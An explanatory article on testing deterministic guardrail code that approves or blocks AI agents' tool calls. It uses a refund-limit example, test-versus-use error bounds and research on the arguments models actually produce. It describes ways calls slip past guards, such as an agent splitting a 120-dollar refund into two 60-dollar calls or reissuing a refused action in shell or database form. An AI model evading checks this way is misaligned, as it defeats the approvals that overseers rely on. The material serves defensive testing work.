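# Testing deterministic guardrails against the tool calls that models actually make

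## What is a deterministic guardrail on tool calls, and how is it usually tested?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task using tools, which are functions that search a database, edit a file, send an email or move money. The model cannot run these functions itself, so it writes a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named function with given arguments. The application around the model then either carries out the request or doesn't. Many developers put a guardrail between the request and its execution. Here, a guardrail means ordinary code that takes a proposed tool call and decides whether to allow it, ask a human or refuse, although people often use the word for a second model that checks the first. No model takes part in the decision, so the guardrail is deterministic, meaning that it always gives the same answer to the same call in the same circumstances.

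Developers mostly test guardrail code like any other code, on inputs they write by hand. In use, the inputs come from a language model, sometimes one that an attacker has steered. It is therefore unclear how well results on handwritten inputs predict the guardrail's decisions on the model's inputs.

### The path of one call

An online shop might have a customer-support agent with a tool, `issue_refund(order_id, amount, note)`, and a policy that refunds over 100 dollars need a human's approval. Refunds are a common example in vendors' guides. OpenAI's *Function calling* lists refunds for lost orders among the things a developer might let a model do, and an official AWS tutorial guards a refund tool with a single line that permits amounts under 1000.

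A customer writes that a lamp arrived broken. The application sends the model this message and a description of each tool, including a machine-readable schema that specifies the function's arguments and their types. The model replies with a call, which consists of the name `issue_refund` and a string of JSON (a text format for structured data) containing the arguments. No money has moved at this stage. One reply can contain several calls, and OpenAI advises developers to assume that it does.

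The application parses the string into an order number, an amount and a note. A schema check then confirms that every required argument is present and has the right type. OpenAI offers a "strict mode" that makes calls adhere reliably to the schema; without it, adherence is best effort. Some tools have no such schema and accept whatever text the model writes. A schema that only requires a number accepts 7,500 as well as 75, so the shop's limit has to be enforced elsewhere.

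The guardrail receives the parsed call and returns a decision. If the decision is "allow", the application runs the function and sends the result back to the model. If it is "ask", the application waits for a person to decide. If the guardrail refuses the call, the model typically gets a rejection message instead of a result and can try something different.

Real products chain several checks. In the Claude Agent SDK, Anthropic's toolkit for building agents, a call can pass through six steps: hooks (the developer's own code, which runs before the tool does), deny rules, ask rules, a general permission mode, allow rules, and finally a callback function that the developer supplies for calls that are still undecided. If an earlier step approves a call, the callback never runs, and Anthropic warns that any permission checks in it are "silently bypassed". A developer who tests only the callback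 will not discover this. One of the permission modes also hands some calls to a classifier model, so those decisions fall outside the definition of a deterministic guardrail.

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, states that where a check is enforced determines which operations are visible and which effects the system can block. For example, a guard on `issue_refund` does not stop a refund that the agent makes through a general-purpose database tool.

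### The guardrail as a function

In symbols, a guardrail is a function

g(call, state) → {allow, ask, refuse}

where *call* is the tool's name and arguments, and *state* is anything else the code may consult, such as the shop's order records or the refunds it has already paid. Published designs vary this a little. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) uses a function of the tool name, the arguments and the state of a database, with only two outcomes, allow and reject. *Agentao* (2026) has all three outcomes and makes the active policy a further input. *LEANGUARD* (2026) adds the history of earlier steps. It allows a call only when at least one permission applies, every requirement holds, no prohibition matches, and the evaluation raised no error.

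Designs differ on that last condition. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, a gate that crashes lets the call through, so that bugs in the gates do not create new obstructions. Under the *LEANGUARD* rule, an error means the call is denied. If the shop's guard crashes on some odd value of `amount`, the first design pays the refund and the second does not. Tests can reveal which design the shop has only if some of their inputs crash the guard.

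The policy and the guardrail are separate things. The policy is the rule that the shop wants to enforce, and the guardrail is the code that is supposed to enforce it. They can disagree in two directions:

- A false allow is a call that the policy forbids and the guardrail lets through. A refund of 750 dollars that goes out without anyone's approval is a false allow, since the policy forbids it in that form.
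- A false block is a call that the policy permits and the guardrail refuses or sends to a human. A 40-dollar refund that lands in a manager's queue is a false block, even if the manager approves it a minute later.

If the guardrail sends a call that is always forbidden to a human for review, it has not let the call through, but whether the call runs now depends on how carefully the human checks it.

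It is easy to write a rule that differs slightly from its requirement. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, a guide to the rule language in one of Amazon's agent products, gives an example that requires refunds to be "$500 or less". The code beneath it permits a refund only when the amount is less than $500, so blocking a refund of exactly $500 is a false block. The mistake is harmless in documentation, but the example has only two requirements and one short rule.

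*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) argues that deterministic enforcement replaces the unstable question of whether the model will obey with the engineering question "is the policy right, is the code right". Formal proof can help with the code. *LEANGUARD* proves that any call its monitor allows satisfies the formal statement of the policy. The guarantee still depends on people having reviewed that statement properly, the monitor receiving accurate information about the environment, and every consequential call passing through the monitor.

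### A refund guard and its tests

Here is a Python guard for the shop. It blocks calls to any tool other than `issue_refund`, blocks refunds on orders that do not exist, and refers refunds over 100 to a human.

```python
LIMIT = 100

def guard(call, state):
    if call["name"] != "issue_refund":
        return "refuse"
    args = call["arguments"]
    if args["order_id"] not in state["orders"]:
        return "refuse"
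    if args["amount"] > LIMIT:
        return "ask"
    return "allow"
```

And here are six tests, each with an input and the decision that the programmer expects:

```python
state = {"orders": {"A17", "A18"}}

def refund(order_id, amount, note):
    return {"name": "issue_refund",
            "arguments": {"order_id": order_id,
                          "amount": amount, "note": note}}

tests = [
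    (refund("A17", 20, "late delivery"),   "allow"),
    (refund("A17", 100, "broken lamp"),    "allow"),
    (refund("A17", 101, "broken lamp"),    "ask"),
    (refund("A18", 750, "wrong item"),     "ask"),
    (refund("B99", 20, "late delivery"),   "refuse"),
    ({"name": "delete_order",
      "arguments": {"order_id": "A17"}},   "refuse"),
]

for call, expected in tests:
    assert guard(call, state) == expected
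```

All six tests pass, and they are reasonable tests. They reach every line of the guard and check both sides of the limit, which would have exposed the mistake in the AWS example. However, every amount is a plain whole number, every order number matches the format in the shop's records, and the state holds no earlier refunds, so no test covers a second refund on the same order.

Each entry in the list is a unit test, which checks one piece of code in isolation from the rest of the program. Each is also hand-written, meaning that a person chose both the input and the expected decision. Testers call the basis for judging which decision is correct an oracle, and here the oracle is the programmer's own reading of the policy. A programmer who misreads the policy will probably make the same mistake in both the guard and the tests, so the tests will still pass.

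In property-based testing, the tester states a rule that should hold for every call, such as "no refund over 100 is ever allowed", and a library generates many calls in search of a counterexample. Fuzzing runs the code on large numbers of generated or altered inputs, many of them malformed, and monitors for crashes and other violations. Differential testing gives the same input to two systems that should agree, such as the guardrail and the payment service behind it, and any disagreement about the amount is worth investigating. In replay, the tester passes tool calls from recorded agent runs through the guardrail without executing them.

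Mutation testing measures the tests rather than the guard. A program makes small deliberate errors in the guard, such as changing "over 100" to "100 or over", and counts how many of these errors cause a test to fail. The six tests would catch that change because one of them uses exactly 100.

### How developers test guardrails now

Hand-written tests are the most common kind. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) examined the code and documentation of 157 open-source agent projects and found conventional tests in 87.3% of them and tests aimed at security or safety in 60.5%. About half had evaluations, benchmarks or similar, a category that includes checks on what the model chooses to do over several steps. Only eight projects (5.1%) had tests for prompt injection (text that someone plants in a web page or file to redirect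 the model) or similar attacks. These figures don't measure the quality of the tests.

A second study of test quality, *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2026), ran the existing test suites of ten popular agent systems and looked in particular at code that depends on the model's output. On average, the tests executed 44% of the lines of that code and caught 33.6% of the errors that mutation tools deliberately introduced. The share of errors caught ranged from under 4% in one system to 71% in another.

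Xiong and colleagues classed 30 of 700 sampled decision points in the model-dependent code as policy guards. The tests exercised every outcome of 15 of them, the best rate for any type of decision rule. They suggest this is because policy checks often sit behind a clean interface, so a test can swap in a stand-in that simply returns "allow" or "deny". Such a test shows that the program obeys a refusal, but not whether the real rule would have refused.

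Vendors also encourage hand-written test cases. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has rule files that govern which commands may run outside its sandbox. OpenAI's *Rules* explains that each rule yields "allow", "prompt" or "forbidden", and that the strictest result wins when several rules match. Whoever writes a rule can attach examples of commands that should and should not match it. OpenAI calls these "inline unit tests", and Codex checks them whenever it loads the file. This is an easy way to catch typing errors, but the examples come from the same person who wrote the rule. AWS's *Policy integration* has a simpler test, in which a script sends a refund request for 750 and prints the response, and a person must check it against a comment stating that the request should be denied.

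A more complete example is *AgentTrustCI* (Gupta, 2026), a Java framework that runs such checks each time developers build a new version of their software. Gupta wrote 55 test cases for it across seven business settings, including support tickets, product catalogues and stock control. Each case contains a user's request, the rules that apply, a stored sequence of tool calls with their results, the agent's final answer, and the verdict the framework should reach. Thirty of the cases contain a fault. Ten of the 25 without one are deliberately tricky, such as a case where a call has an unusual but permitted value.

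The framework runs three sets of checks on each stored sequence. The policy checks resemble what a guardrail does at run time. For each call, they check whether the tool is on the permitted or forbidden list, whether the required arguments are present and the prohibited ones absent, and whether restricted arguments have permitted values. The other two sets compare the final answer with the tool results and check the order of the calls. A component called MockAgent returns the stored sequence, so no live model is involved.

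AgentTrustCI classified all 55 cases correctly, but Gupta cautions that they are "neither independently sampled production executions nor a held-out generalization benchmark", and the absence of false alarms on the 25 faultless cases is not an estimate of the false-alarm rate in use. Gupta built each of the other 30 cases around a fault that exactly one of three sets of checks could detect, with ten faults per set. The policy checks alone were therefore bound to score 35 out of 55, and only ten of the faults test them. The perfect score shows that the code does what Gupta intended in the situations Gupta had in mind, which is worth knowing before a release but is about as much as a suite of this kind can show.

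Gupta also says that better evidence would require sequences from real workflows, two reviewers who label them independently, and checks that stay fixed while developers score them on sequences they have not used before. The paper leaves this to future work.

### Determinism and correctness

A deterministic guardrail can still be wrong, so determinism doesn't justify testing it less than a model. As Ravindran and Deochake (2026) write in *ToolGuardian*, "determinism is not the same as correctness". Their system vets third-party tools before an agent may use them, then authorises individual uses according to the task. A solver derives each decision from rules they wrote in a logic language. If a rule is wrong, or an exception or a fact about a tool is missing, the system will make the same wrong decision every time.

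Ravindran and Deochake tested three versions of the run-time policy on 20 scenarios: the logic rules, an equivalent in ordinary Python, and a language model with the rules in its prompt. All three got 20 out of 20. Since the language model is not deterministic, a perfect score on these scenarios did not require determinism. Ravindran and Deochake note that they designed the scenarios together with the rules. They interpret the result as evidence that the implementations match the specification, and do not extend it to deployment.

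They then removed the Python version's rules for combinations of steps, such as reading sensitive data and then contacting an outside service. The weakened version was as deterministic as before. It still handled all 12 single-call scenarios correctly, but only four of the eight with several steps, and all four errors were false allows. It would have had a perfect score if the test suite had contained only single calls, as the refund guard's does. For future work they recommend tests that cover every rule, mutation tests, formal statements of the most important safety properties, and scenarios from people who did not write the policy.

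## Why can policy code pass all its tests and still fail in use?

A guardrail's test score depends on the inputs in its test suite. To judge whether a good score will carry over to real use, a developer has to compare those inputs with the ones the guardrail receives in operation. Basic probability theory makes that comparison exact.

### Two error rates

Write x for one input to the guardrail, meaning a call together with the state at that moment, and p(x) for the decision that the policy requires. Let D be the operational distribution, which gives each input the probability with which it turns up in real use. The error rate of a guardrail g under D is the expected share of inputs on which g differs from the policy:

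err_D(g) = Σ D(x) · [g(x) ≠ p(x)]

The sum runs over all inputs, and the bracket equals 1 if the two decisions differ and 0 if they agree, so false allows and false blocks both count.

A test suite also has a distribution, T. For the six refund tests, T gives each of the six inputs probability 1/6 and every other input probability zero. Tests from T estimate err_T(g), the error rate under T, but the developer wants to know err_D(g).

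To see how far apart the two can be, let E be the set of inputs on which the guardrail is wrong. Then err_D(g) is the probability of E under D, and err_T(g) is its probability under T. The total variation distance between two distributions, TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one set of inputs. Therefore

|err_D(g) − err_T(g)| ≤ TV(D, T)

The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no inputs in common. At 1, the inequality allows any difference between the two rates, up to 100 percentage points. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) studies the same problem for classifiers trained on one kind of data and used on another.

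Hand-written suites tend to be near the useless end of this scale. Real customers will almost never produce the exact order numbers, amounts and notes in the six tests. A developer can do better by grouping inputs so that the guard is either right on every input in a group or wrong on every one. The refund guard never reads the note, so calls that differ only in their notes can share a group. The six tests may overlap a good deal with real use when measured by group. But each grouping is an assumption about the code, and a programmer who groups the number 750 with the text "750" has assumed that the fault in the next example can't occur.

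### A hundred wrong decisions a day

Suppose the shop has no schema check and its payment service accepts amounts as numbers or text. All six tests use numbers. In use, 2% of the model's calls send the amount as text, and 10% of those exceed the limit (these figures are invented). Python cannot compare text with a number, so the guard crashes on every call that sends text. Suppose also that a crash lets the call through, as it does in *Reason Less, Verify More*.

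Nine in ten of the text calls are for 100 dollars or less. The policy permits those anyway, so the outcome is correct by luck. The rest are false allows:

0.02 × 0.10 = 0.002

The policy code makes no errors in testing but decides 0.2% of calls wrongly in use. At 50,000 calls a day, it allows 100 large refunds a day that nobody approved.

If a crash blocks the call instead, all 1,000 text calls a day get the wrong decision. Of these, 900 are false blocks, and the other 100 are large refunds that the policy would send to a human but the guard refuses. The error rate rises tenfold to 2%, although no money leaves without approval. Developers should therefore count false allows and false blocks separately.

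Even if the tests had matched real use in everything except amounts written as text, the total variation distance would still be 0.02, and the error rate in use could be as high as 2% under the inequality. The guard that blocks on a crash has exactly that error rate. Tightening the bound requires knowing how the guard handles text amounts.

### Where the gap comes from

Nobody wrote down that an amount could arrive as text. The programmer built all the refund tests with one helper function and typed plain numbers into it, so 50 more tests built the same way would not have covered text amounts.

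Policy code can also fail on sequences of calls. Suppose the shop's limit applies to the total refunded on an order, and the model issues two 60-dollar refunds for the same lamp. The guard checks each call alone and allows both, so the customer receives 120 dollars without approval. Problems of this kind are common in practice. When *LEANGUARD* monitored five Qwen models on simulated customer-service tasks, it stopped 1,702 calls, and 411 of them lacked a required earlier step. In most of those 411, the agent had acted before authenticating the customer or looking up the record. The count is somewhat inflated, because 164 of the 411 were stopped only by two rules that are stricter than the benchmark's own policy.

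A guard can also fail because of state the tests did not set up. The refund tests use a shop with two orders, neither of which has an owner or a history. In a real shop, staff may already have refunded an order in full, or the order may belong to someone else. In the LEANGUARD runs, 268 of the stopped calls involved something the customer did not own. Even a guard that adds up earlier refunds will allow two refund calls in the same reply if the application checks both before recording either. LEANGUARD avoids this by recording a reservation before each tool runs, so that later checks account for actions still in progress.

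More realistic inputs do nothing about a misread policy. If the programmer thinks the limit applies to each refund and the manager meant each order, the programmer will write a test that expects "allow" for the second 60 dollars, and it will pass. Tian (2024), in *Lecture 2*, gives a version of the learning bound with an extra term for cases where the correct answers differ between the two settings. Applied to a fixed guardrail, with q(x) for the decision that the tester expects, it becomes

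err_D(g) ≤ P_T(g ≠ q) + P_T(q ≠ p) + TV(D, T)

where P_T means probability under T. The first term is the rate of failing tests. The second is the rate at which the tester's own expectations are wrong, and no test run can measure it, because q is the only oracle the tests have.

Formal proof has the same weakness, because it assumes that the formal statement of the policy is correct. In the LEANGUARD runs where refusals came with an explanation, a language model judge flagged 88 episodes as breaking the written policy, although every call that ran in them satisfied the formal policy. An audit found that the judge was sometimes wrong, but also that the formal policy omitted some requirements and that some records of customer consent were incorrect.

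### Refusals change the calls that follow

D depends on what the guardrail does, although the discussion so far has treated D as fixed. When a model receives a refusal, it often writes another call that it would not have written otherwise.

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives a mathematical analysis of predictive models that change the data they are used on. For example, a bank that predicts an applicant will default may charge a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. The paper writes D(θ) for the distribution of data that arises once a model with parameters θ is in use. By analogy, the relevant error rate for a guardrail g is the one under D(g), the distribution of inputs that arises with g in place. A tester who runs g on calls recorded without any guardrail measures its error under a different distribution. Perdomo and colleagues call this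 kind of quantity "decoupled", because one rule produces the data and another is judged on it. Their framework also assumes that the same rule always leads to the same distribution, which fails for a guardrail whenever the vendor updates the model behind the agent.

LEANGUARD tested the same policy under two conditions that differed only in the refusal message. When the message stated only that the call had not run, agents made 983 blocked calls for 620 distinct actions. When it named the broken rule and gave a hint, they made 719 blocked calls for 526 distinct actions. The number of refused actions that went through after the agent met the missing requirement rose from 34 to 48. Each task ran once per condition with random sampling, so some of the difference may be chance.

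The form of a call can also change after a rejection. *Environment Steering* (2026) describes a system that returns feedback on a rejected call and prompts the model to write its next attempt as a database statement, which the system then checks. A test suite containing only first attempts would not include these statements.

If the model repeats a refused call exactly and the state has not changed, a deterministic guardrail will refuse it again. Each repeat adds a correct decision, which lowers the error rate per call without preventing any bad refunds. Altered calls are more of a concern. A model that learns that a refund of 120 dollars needs approval might propose two refunds of 60 instead, even with no attacker involved. Suppose a guard misses 2% of the forms a forbidden refund can take. If the model tries three forms chosen independently, the chance that at least one gets through is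 1 − 0.98³, or about 5.9%. Real retries aren't independent, so this is only a rough illustration.

### The operational profile

Software engineers were dealing with the gap between how software is tested and how it is used decades before language models. In *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, Musa (1993) set out a systematic way to describe how people will use a system and to allocate development and testing effort accordingly. An operational profile lists all of a system's operations and the probability of each.

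Musa explains the procedure in StickyMinds' *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper*, using an example adapted from an AT&T call-forwarding service. Processing fax calls made up 17% of use, so it received 85 of the 500 test cases. Within each operation, testers chose between classes of input, such as local and other numbers, with equal probability. Musa says it is usually not hard to estimate how often each operation is used, since the business side of a company often has the figures, and that even an inaccurate profile of use is far better than none. He also reports that customers' problem reports fell by a factor of ten when AT&T applied the whole method to a switching system, but this was one product, and the method includes much more than the profile.

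A profile at Musa's level of detail would be too coarse for a guardrail. It might show that refunds make up 17% of an agent's calls without showing that one in 50 of those refund calls gives the amount as text. *Application of Statistical Science to Testing and Evaluating Software Intensive Systems* (Poore and Trammell, 1999) describes a more detailed tool, the usage model. It consists of the states a system can be in during use and the probability of each step from one state to the next, so it generates whole sequences. However, these probabilities depend only on the current state, not on earlier ones. To represent the two refunds of 60, the tester would have to split "order open" into "order open, nothing refunded" and "order open, 60 refunded", and the number of states grows quickly.

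The profile is an estimate. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) applies the idea to systems of several language-model agents. It divides the inputs into classes and uses a usage log to estimate each class's share as a range, which narrows as the log grows. It then carries the remaining uncertainty into the final reliability figure.

### Finding faults and estimating reliability

In *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998) distinguish two purposes of testing. Debug testing looks for faults to fix, and it favours inputs that seem likely to fail. Operational testing draws inputs from the operational profile to estimate how often the program will fail in use. If testers choose inputs any other way, Frankl and colleagues write, the chance of meeting a failure "bears no necessary relation to the failure probability in operational use".

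Counting faults doesn't solve this, because faults differ greatly in how often they cause failures. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, cites a study by Adams of nine large IBM products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of use. Removing 100 such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2.

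One argument for hand-written tests is that random sampling is a poor way to find many faults. If someone mistypes the refund guard so that it sends refunds of exactly 100 dollars to a human, and one call in 10,000 is for exactly that amount, a sample of 1,000 real calls has less than a 10% chance of including one. A hand-written test at 100 dollars catches the mistake every time, and any competent tester would know to check that amount because the policy states the limit.

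Frankl and colleagues' simplest model shows when this reply succeeds. A program has one fault, which causes a failure with probability q on an input from real use and with probability d on an input that the debug tester picks. Testers fix the fault if they find it. After n tests, the expected failure probability in use is

q(1 − d)ⁿ for debug testing, and q(1 − q)ⁿ for operational testing

Debug testing is better exactly when d, the chance that a debug test reveals the fault, is greater than q, the chance that a call from real use does. For the text amounts in the refund example, q is 0.002, so 100 calls sampled from real use have an 18% chance of revealing the fault and 1,000 have an 86% chance. A tester who thinks of trying a large amount as text will find the fault immediately, but if the tester never thinks of it, d is zero and more debug tests won't help.

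When a program has several faults, the number that testing finds can be a misleading measure of reliability. In one of Frankl and colleagues' examples, a program fails on 1.5% of inputs because of one large fault (1%) and five small ones (0.1% each), and the target is a failure rate of at most 1%. A debug tester with six tests is certain to find four of the small faults but has only a 1% chance of finding the large fault and a 1% chance of finding the fifth small one. This gives the debug tester a 2% chance of reaching the target, compared with 5.8% for operational testing, which runs six inputs drawn at random from real use. In another of their examples, debug testing is ahead after 400 tests, but operational testing overtakes it at about 1,318, because the debug tester has by then fixed the one big fault and has almost no chance of hitting the 19 small ones.

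These models assume that testers notice every failure and that every fix works. A misread policy violates the first assumption under either kind of testing. The models also treat all failures as equally serious, though one unapproved refund of $75,000 would cost a shop more than a hundred unapproved refunds of $101. Poore and Trammell warn that critical but rarely used features need special attention in profile-based testing.

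Hand-written cases are therefore better for testing limits that the policy states and rare calls where a mistake would be serious. Sampled calls are better for finding input forms common in use that nobody anticipated. They also give a more direct estimate of the error rate, though its precision depends on the number of calls. An average over D offers little reassurance against an attacker, who would pick the worst input rather than a typical one.

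Zhao points out that a single set of tests can serve both purposes through importance sampling if the tester knows how often each kind of input appears in the tests relative to use. Suppose half of the refund tests use text amounts, compared with 2% of real calls. Each text test then gets a weight of 0.02/0.5, or 0.04. If one in ten of them fails and all the numeric tests pass, the estimated error in use is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.04 = 0.002, the correct figure. The method can't account for any form of input that the tests omit, since there is no result to reweight, so the tester must first know which forms the model produces.

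## What do models actually put into tool calls?

To weight test results by real use, a tester needs to know which forms of input the model produces and how often. Research from 2025 and 2026 gives some of these figures. The largest collections all record coding agents, and the studies of faulty arguments mostly use benchmarks.

### Which tools the calls go to

The largest count of tool calls comes from GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) analysed a sample of 774.7 million calls that Copilot's agent made in the first week of June 2026. Of these calls, 35.0% read a file, 17.0% ran a terminal command, and 9.8% replaced text in a file. The agent had more than 40 tools, but 11 of them accounted for over 90% of the calls.

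Terminal commands go to a shell, a program that runs instructions written as text. They make up a higher share of calls in public logs. *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) covers 28.5 million calls from GitHub's cloud agents on 40,565 public repositories, and 37.4% of them involved the shell. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) contains 2.0 million calls from the logs of developers who had agreed to share them, and over 45% of those calls involved the shell.

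A guard can read the amount in a refund call because the amount has its own field. But a shell call usually puts everything in one string, so the guard has to determine what running that string would do.

Sometimes a guard can't judge a call even from its full arguments. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) recorded 432,510 calls that 43 developers' agents made in Claude Code (Anthropic's coding agent) and Codex. About 61,000 of the 253,000 Codex calls with usable timings used a tool that sends input to a running command or waits for it to finish. The effect of such a call depends on which program is running, so a guard has to keep track of that to judge the call.

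The mix also depends on the user. Liu and colleagues classified 41.7% of Copilot's users as having agents that mostly read and search, and 11.0% as having agents that mostly run terminal commands. An operational profile averaged over both groups would not describe either group very well.

### Errors in the arguments

In *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) sorted faulty calls into six types. They tested 18 open-weight models (which anyone can download) on 750 prompts from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a widely used benchmark that compares each call with accepted answers. They also ran five of the models on 35,781 prompts from Glaive, a public set of sample conversations. The table shows the share of prompts that produced each error, for the most accurate model on the Berkeley prompts and for a smaller one on both sets.

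| Error | Example with the refund tool | watt-tool-70B, Berkeley | Qwen3-8B, Berkeley | Qwen3-8B, Glaive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong value in a valid form | 57 dollars instead of 75 | 4.12% | 5.46% | 4.77% |
| Wrong type | the amount as text | 2.80% | 4.13% | 0.03% |
| Broken syntax | a missing bracket | 1.07% | 0.13% | 0.00% |
| Missing argument | no order number | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.53% |
| Invented tool or argument name | `sum` instead of `amount` | 0.27% | 0.40% | 0.49% |
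| Unnecessary call | a refund for someone who asked about delivery | 0.26% | 0.93% | 0.79% |

Wrong values are the most common error in all three columns. Type error rates vary the most. For four of the five models that ran on both sets, type errors were roughly a hundred times rarer on Glaive than on Berkeley. A likely reason is that the Berkeley prompts include 150 for Java and JavaScript tools, which the models handled much worse than Python tools, while the Glaive prompts all use Python. Testers therefore need to know what kind of tools a model was calling to interpret its rate of type errors.

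The fifth model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, made type errors on 37.07% of the Berkeley prompts and 19.14% of the Glaive prompts. Hermes 3, which other developers built from the same base model and tuned for tool use, made them on 5.07% and 0.06%. In the earlier example, we invented the figure of 2% of refund calls that gave the amount as text, but it falls well within this range.

Other studies use similar categories. *Butterfly Effects in Toolchains* (2025) adds values outside the range a tool accepts and values in the wrong format. *A Framework for Testing and Adapting REST APIs as LLM Tools* (2025) gives a real case of an invented argument name, in which an agent wrote `show_assigned_departments` where the tool expected `cansee_assigned_department`. The refund guard would crash if a model misnamed either of the arguments it reads, just as it crashes when the amount is text.

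Yeats and colleagues did not test the leading closed models, but *AgentEscapeBench* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning with unfamiliar tools, includes several. At one difficulty level, GPT-5 left out a required argument 8.7 times per task on average, and the later GPT-5.4 did so 0.7 times. At the hardest level, the averages were 1.1 for GPT-5.4, 0.5 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.3 for Claude Opus 4.6. None of these three made calls in the wrong format at any level. Newer models seem to make fewer malformed calls, but they still sometimes leave out required arguments when the task is hard.

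A guardrail can be right to allow a call that contains a model's mistake. If the model mistakenly refunds 57 dollars instead of 75, the guardrail should allow the call because the policy permits it. Malformed calls are more directly relevant to the guardrail, because they may take forms that its programmer never tried.

### What a schema removes and what it leaves

Schema-constrained decoding prevents most malformed calls. A model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Under constrained decoding, a program sets the probability of any token the schema doesn't permit at that point to zero, so the model can't choose it. If the schema requires the amount to be a number, the next token after `"amount":` can begin with a digit but not with a quotation mark, so the model cannot send the amount as text. This also prevents unclosed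 brackets, missing required arguments and, if the schema forbids extra fields, invented argument names.

A schema does nothing about a wrong value in a valid format, or a call that the model should not have made. In the table, those two types account for 4.4 of watt-tool-70B's 8.8 percentage points of error on the Berkeley prompts (about half), and 5.6 of Qwen3-8B's 6.6 points on Glaive (about five in six).

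Even this assumes that every malformed call would have become a correct one. If a customer asks for a refund without giving an order number, an unconstrained model might leave the argument out, and a schema check would catch the omission. A constrained model has to write some value if it calls the tool. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, cites a study in which models tended to make up plausible values for missing information instead of asking the user. If the made-up number belongs to another customer's order, the refund guard, which only checks that the order exists, will allow the call, and the error will look like a normal refund.

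A schema also rejects only the values its author ruled out. If it accepts any number, it accepts minus 50, and the refund guard allows that too because minus 50 is not over 100. Extreme values can prevent a policy check from running. In *One Policy, Four Interception Points*, Shaw (2026) sent generated calls through four places where a system he designed enforces the same policy. At one of them, extremely large but well-formed integers caused an error before the call reached the code that applies the policy. Depending on the configuration, the system then either refused the call without recording a decision or failed to stop it. The calls were synthetic, so they don't show how often a model would send such a number.

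For a shell tool, the schema typically guarantees that the command is a string, which says almost nothing about what the command does.

### One action in several forms

An agent may be able to request the same refund through `issue_refund`, in a line of Python or as a shell command. *ToolRosetta* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) measures how much the form matters to guards that are themselves language models. The researchers took 1,938 steps from two agent-safety benchmarks and had a program rewrite each proposed call as Python and as a shell command. The user's request, the earlier steps and the correct verdict stayed the same. The program then converted each rewritten call back and confirmed that it matched the original. The researchers also made dummy changes, such as adding a space at the end, to measure how often the guards changed their verdicts for no good reason.

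Five of the eleven guards were specialised models built to judge agents. On one benchmark, four of these five had false-positive rates 21 to 47 percentage points higher when the calls were in shell form, so they blocked many more harmless steps. TS-Guard's rate, for example, rose from 7.8% to 29%. The fifth, StepGuard, hardly changed, and none of the two frontier models' error rates moved by more than 3.4 points. Demirkiran and Ernstberger say five guards are too few to show which property explains the difference.

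These figures don't estimate how ordinary code would behave, because a change in wording may shift a model's judgement only a little but can send code down a different branch. The refund guard refuses every call to a tool other than `issue_refund`, so it would block all refunds in shell form, including the permitted ones. A guard that allowed unknown tools by default would let them all through. For code too, a score on structured calls is little evidence of performance on shell calls unless something translates one form into the other before the guard runs.

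Demirkiran and Ernstberger wrote such a translator in about 40 lines. It removes the whole shift for their rewritten calls because it restores the guard's original input, but they warn that it is no defence for arbitrary code that an agent writes. The shell form also keeps an argument's value but not its type, so the number 750 and the text "750" can look identical in a command. A translator that doesn't consult the tool's schema could therefore pass the refund guard the kind of text amount that crashes it.

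### Differences between models, versions and agent software

The form of an agent's calls can also change without anyone rewriting them. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (Badertdinov and Golubev, 2026) analysed 143,209 recorded runs by 117 models on programming tasks. In the same generic agent program, Claude Opus 4.6 used a command that prints a chosen range of lines for 6.9% of its file reads, while Opus 4.7 used it for 58.8%.

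The probability of this group of calls differs by 51.9 points between the two versions, so the total variation distance between their file reads is at least 0.519. Even if tests matched Opus 4.6's reads perfectly, the bound from the previous section would still allow their estimate of the error rate on Opus 4.7's reads to be off by more than 50 points.

Small details of tool calls also change between model versions. Opus 4.6 used an output-shortening option in 22.7% of its test runs, and Opus 5 used it in 99.8%. A guard that permitted only the exact test command without that option would wrongly block most test runs after the upgrade.

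The agent software has at least as much influence. The next table shows how two models edited files in a generic program and in their own vendor's product. The rows don't add up to 100% because the models also edited files in other ways.

| Model and agent software | Built-in edit tool | Shell redirection | Python script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7, generic program | 37.0% | 24.4% | 4.6% |
| Opus 4.7, Claude Code | 92.4% | 5.4% | 0.2% |
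| GPT-5.5, generic program | 0.5% | 14.9% | 69.0% |
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 30.9% | 7.1% | 54.6% |

Suppose a developer protects certain files with a guard on the built-in edit tool. The guard would check 92.4% of Opus 4.7's edits in Claude Code, but only one in 200 of GPT-5.5's edits in the generic program. The guard's tests would pass in both cases.

The number of calls also varies with reasoning effort. Opus 4.8 in Claude Code made 31.3 calls per task at the lowest effort and 54.4 at the highest. Newer versions do not always make more calls. Under the generic program, GPT-5.4 made 24.4 calls per task and the later GPT-5.6 Sol made 12.8.

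Badertdinov and Golubev classified the calls with a rule-based program, which agreed with a panel of six language models on the main operation in 82.4% of the cases where the panel had a clear view. Small differences may therefore be noise, but misclassification is unlikely to explain a jump from 37.0% to 92.4%. They also used eight summary measures of an agent's behaviour to identify its exact combination of model, software and settings from 111 candidates. This succeeded in 85.1% of attempts, compared with 0.9% for guessing, though differences in the tasks may have helped. Even so, an operational profile borrowed from another team's agent probably won't match the developer's own.

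### Length, compound commands and retries

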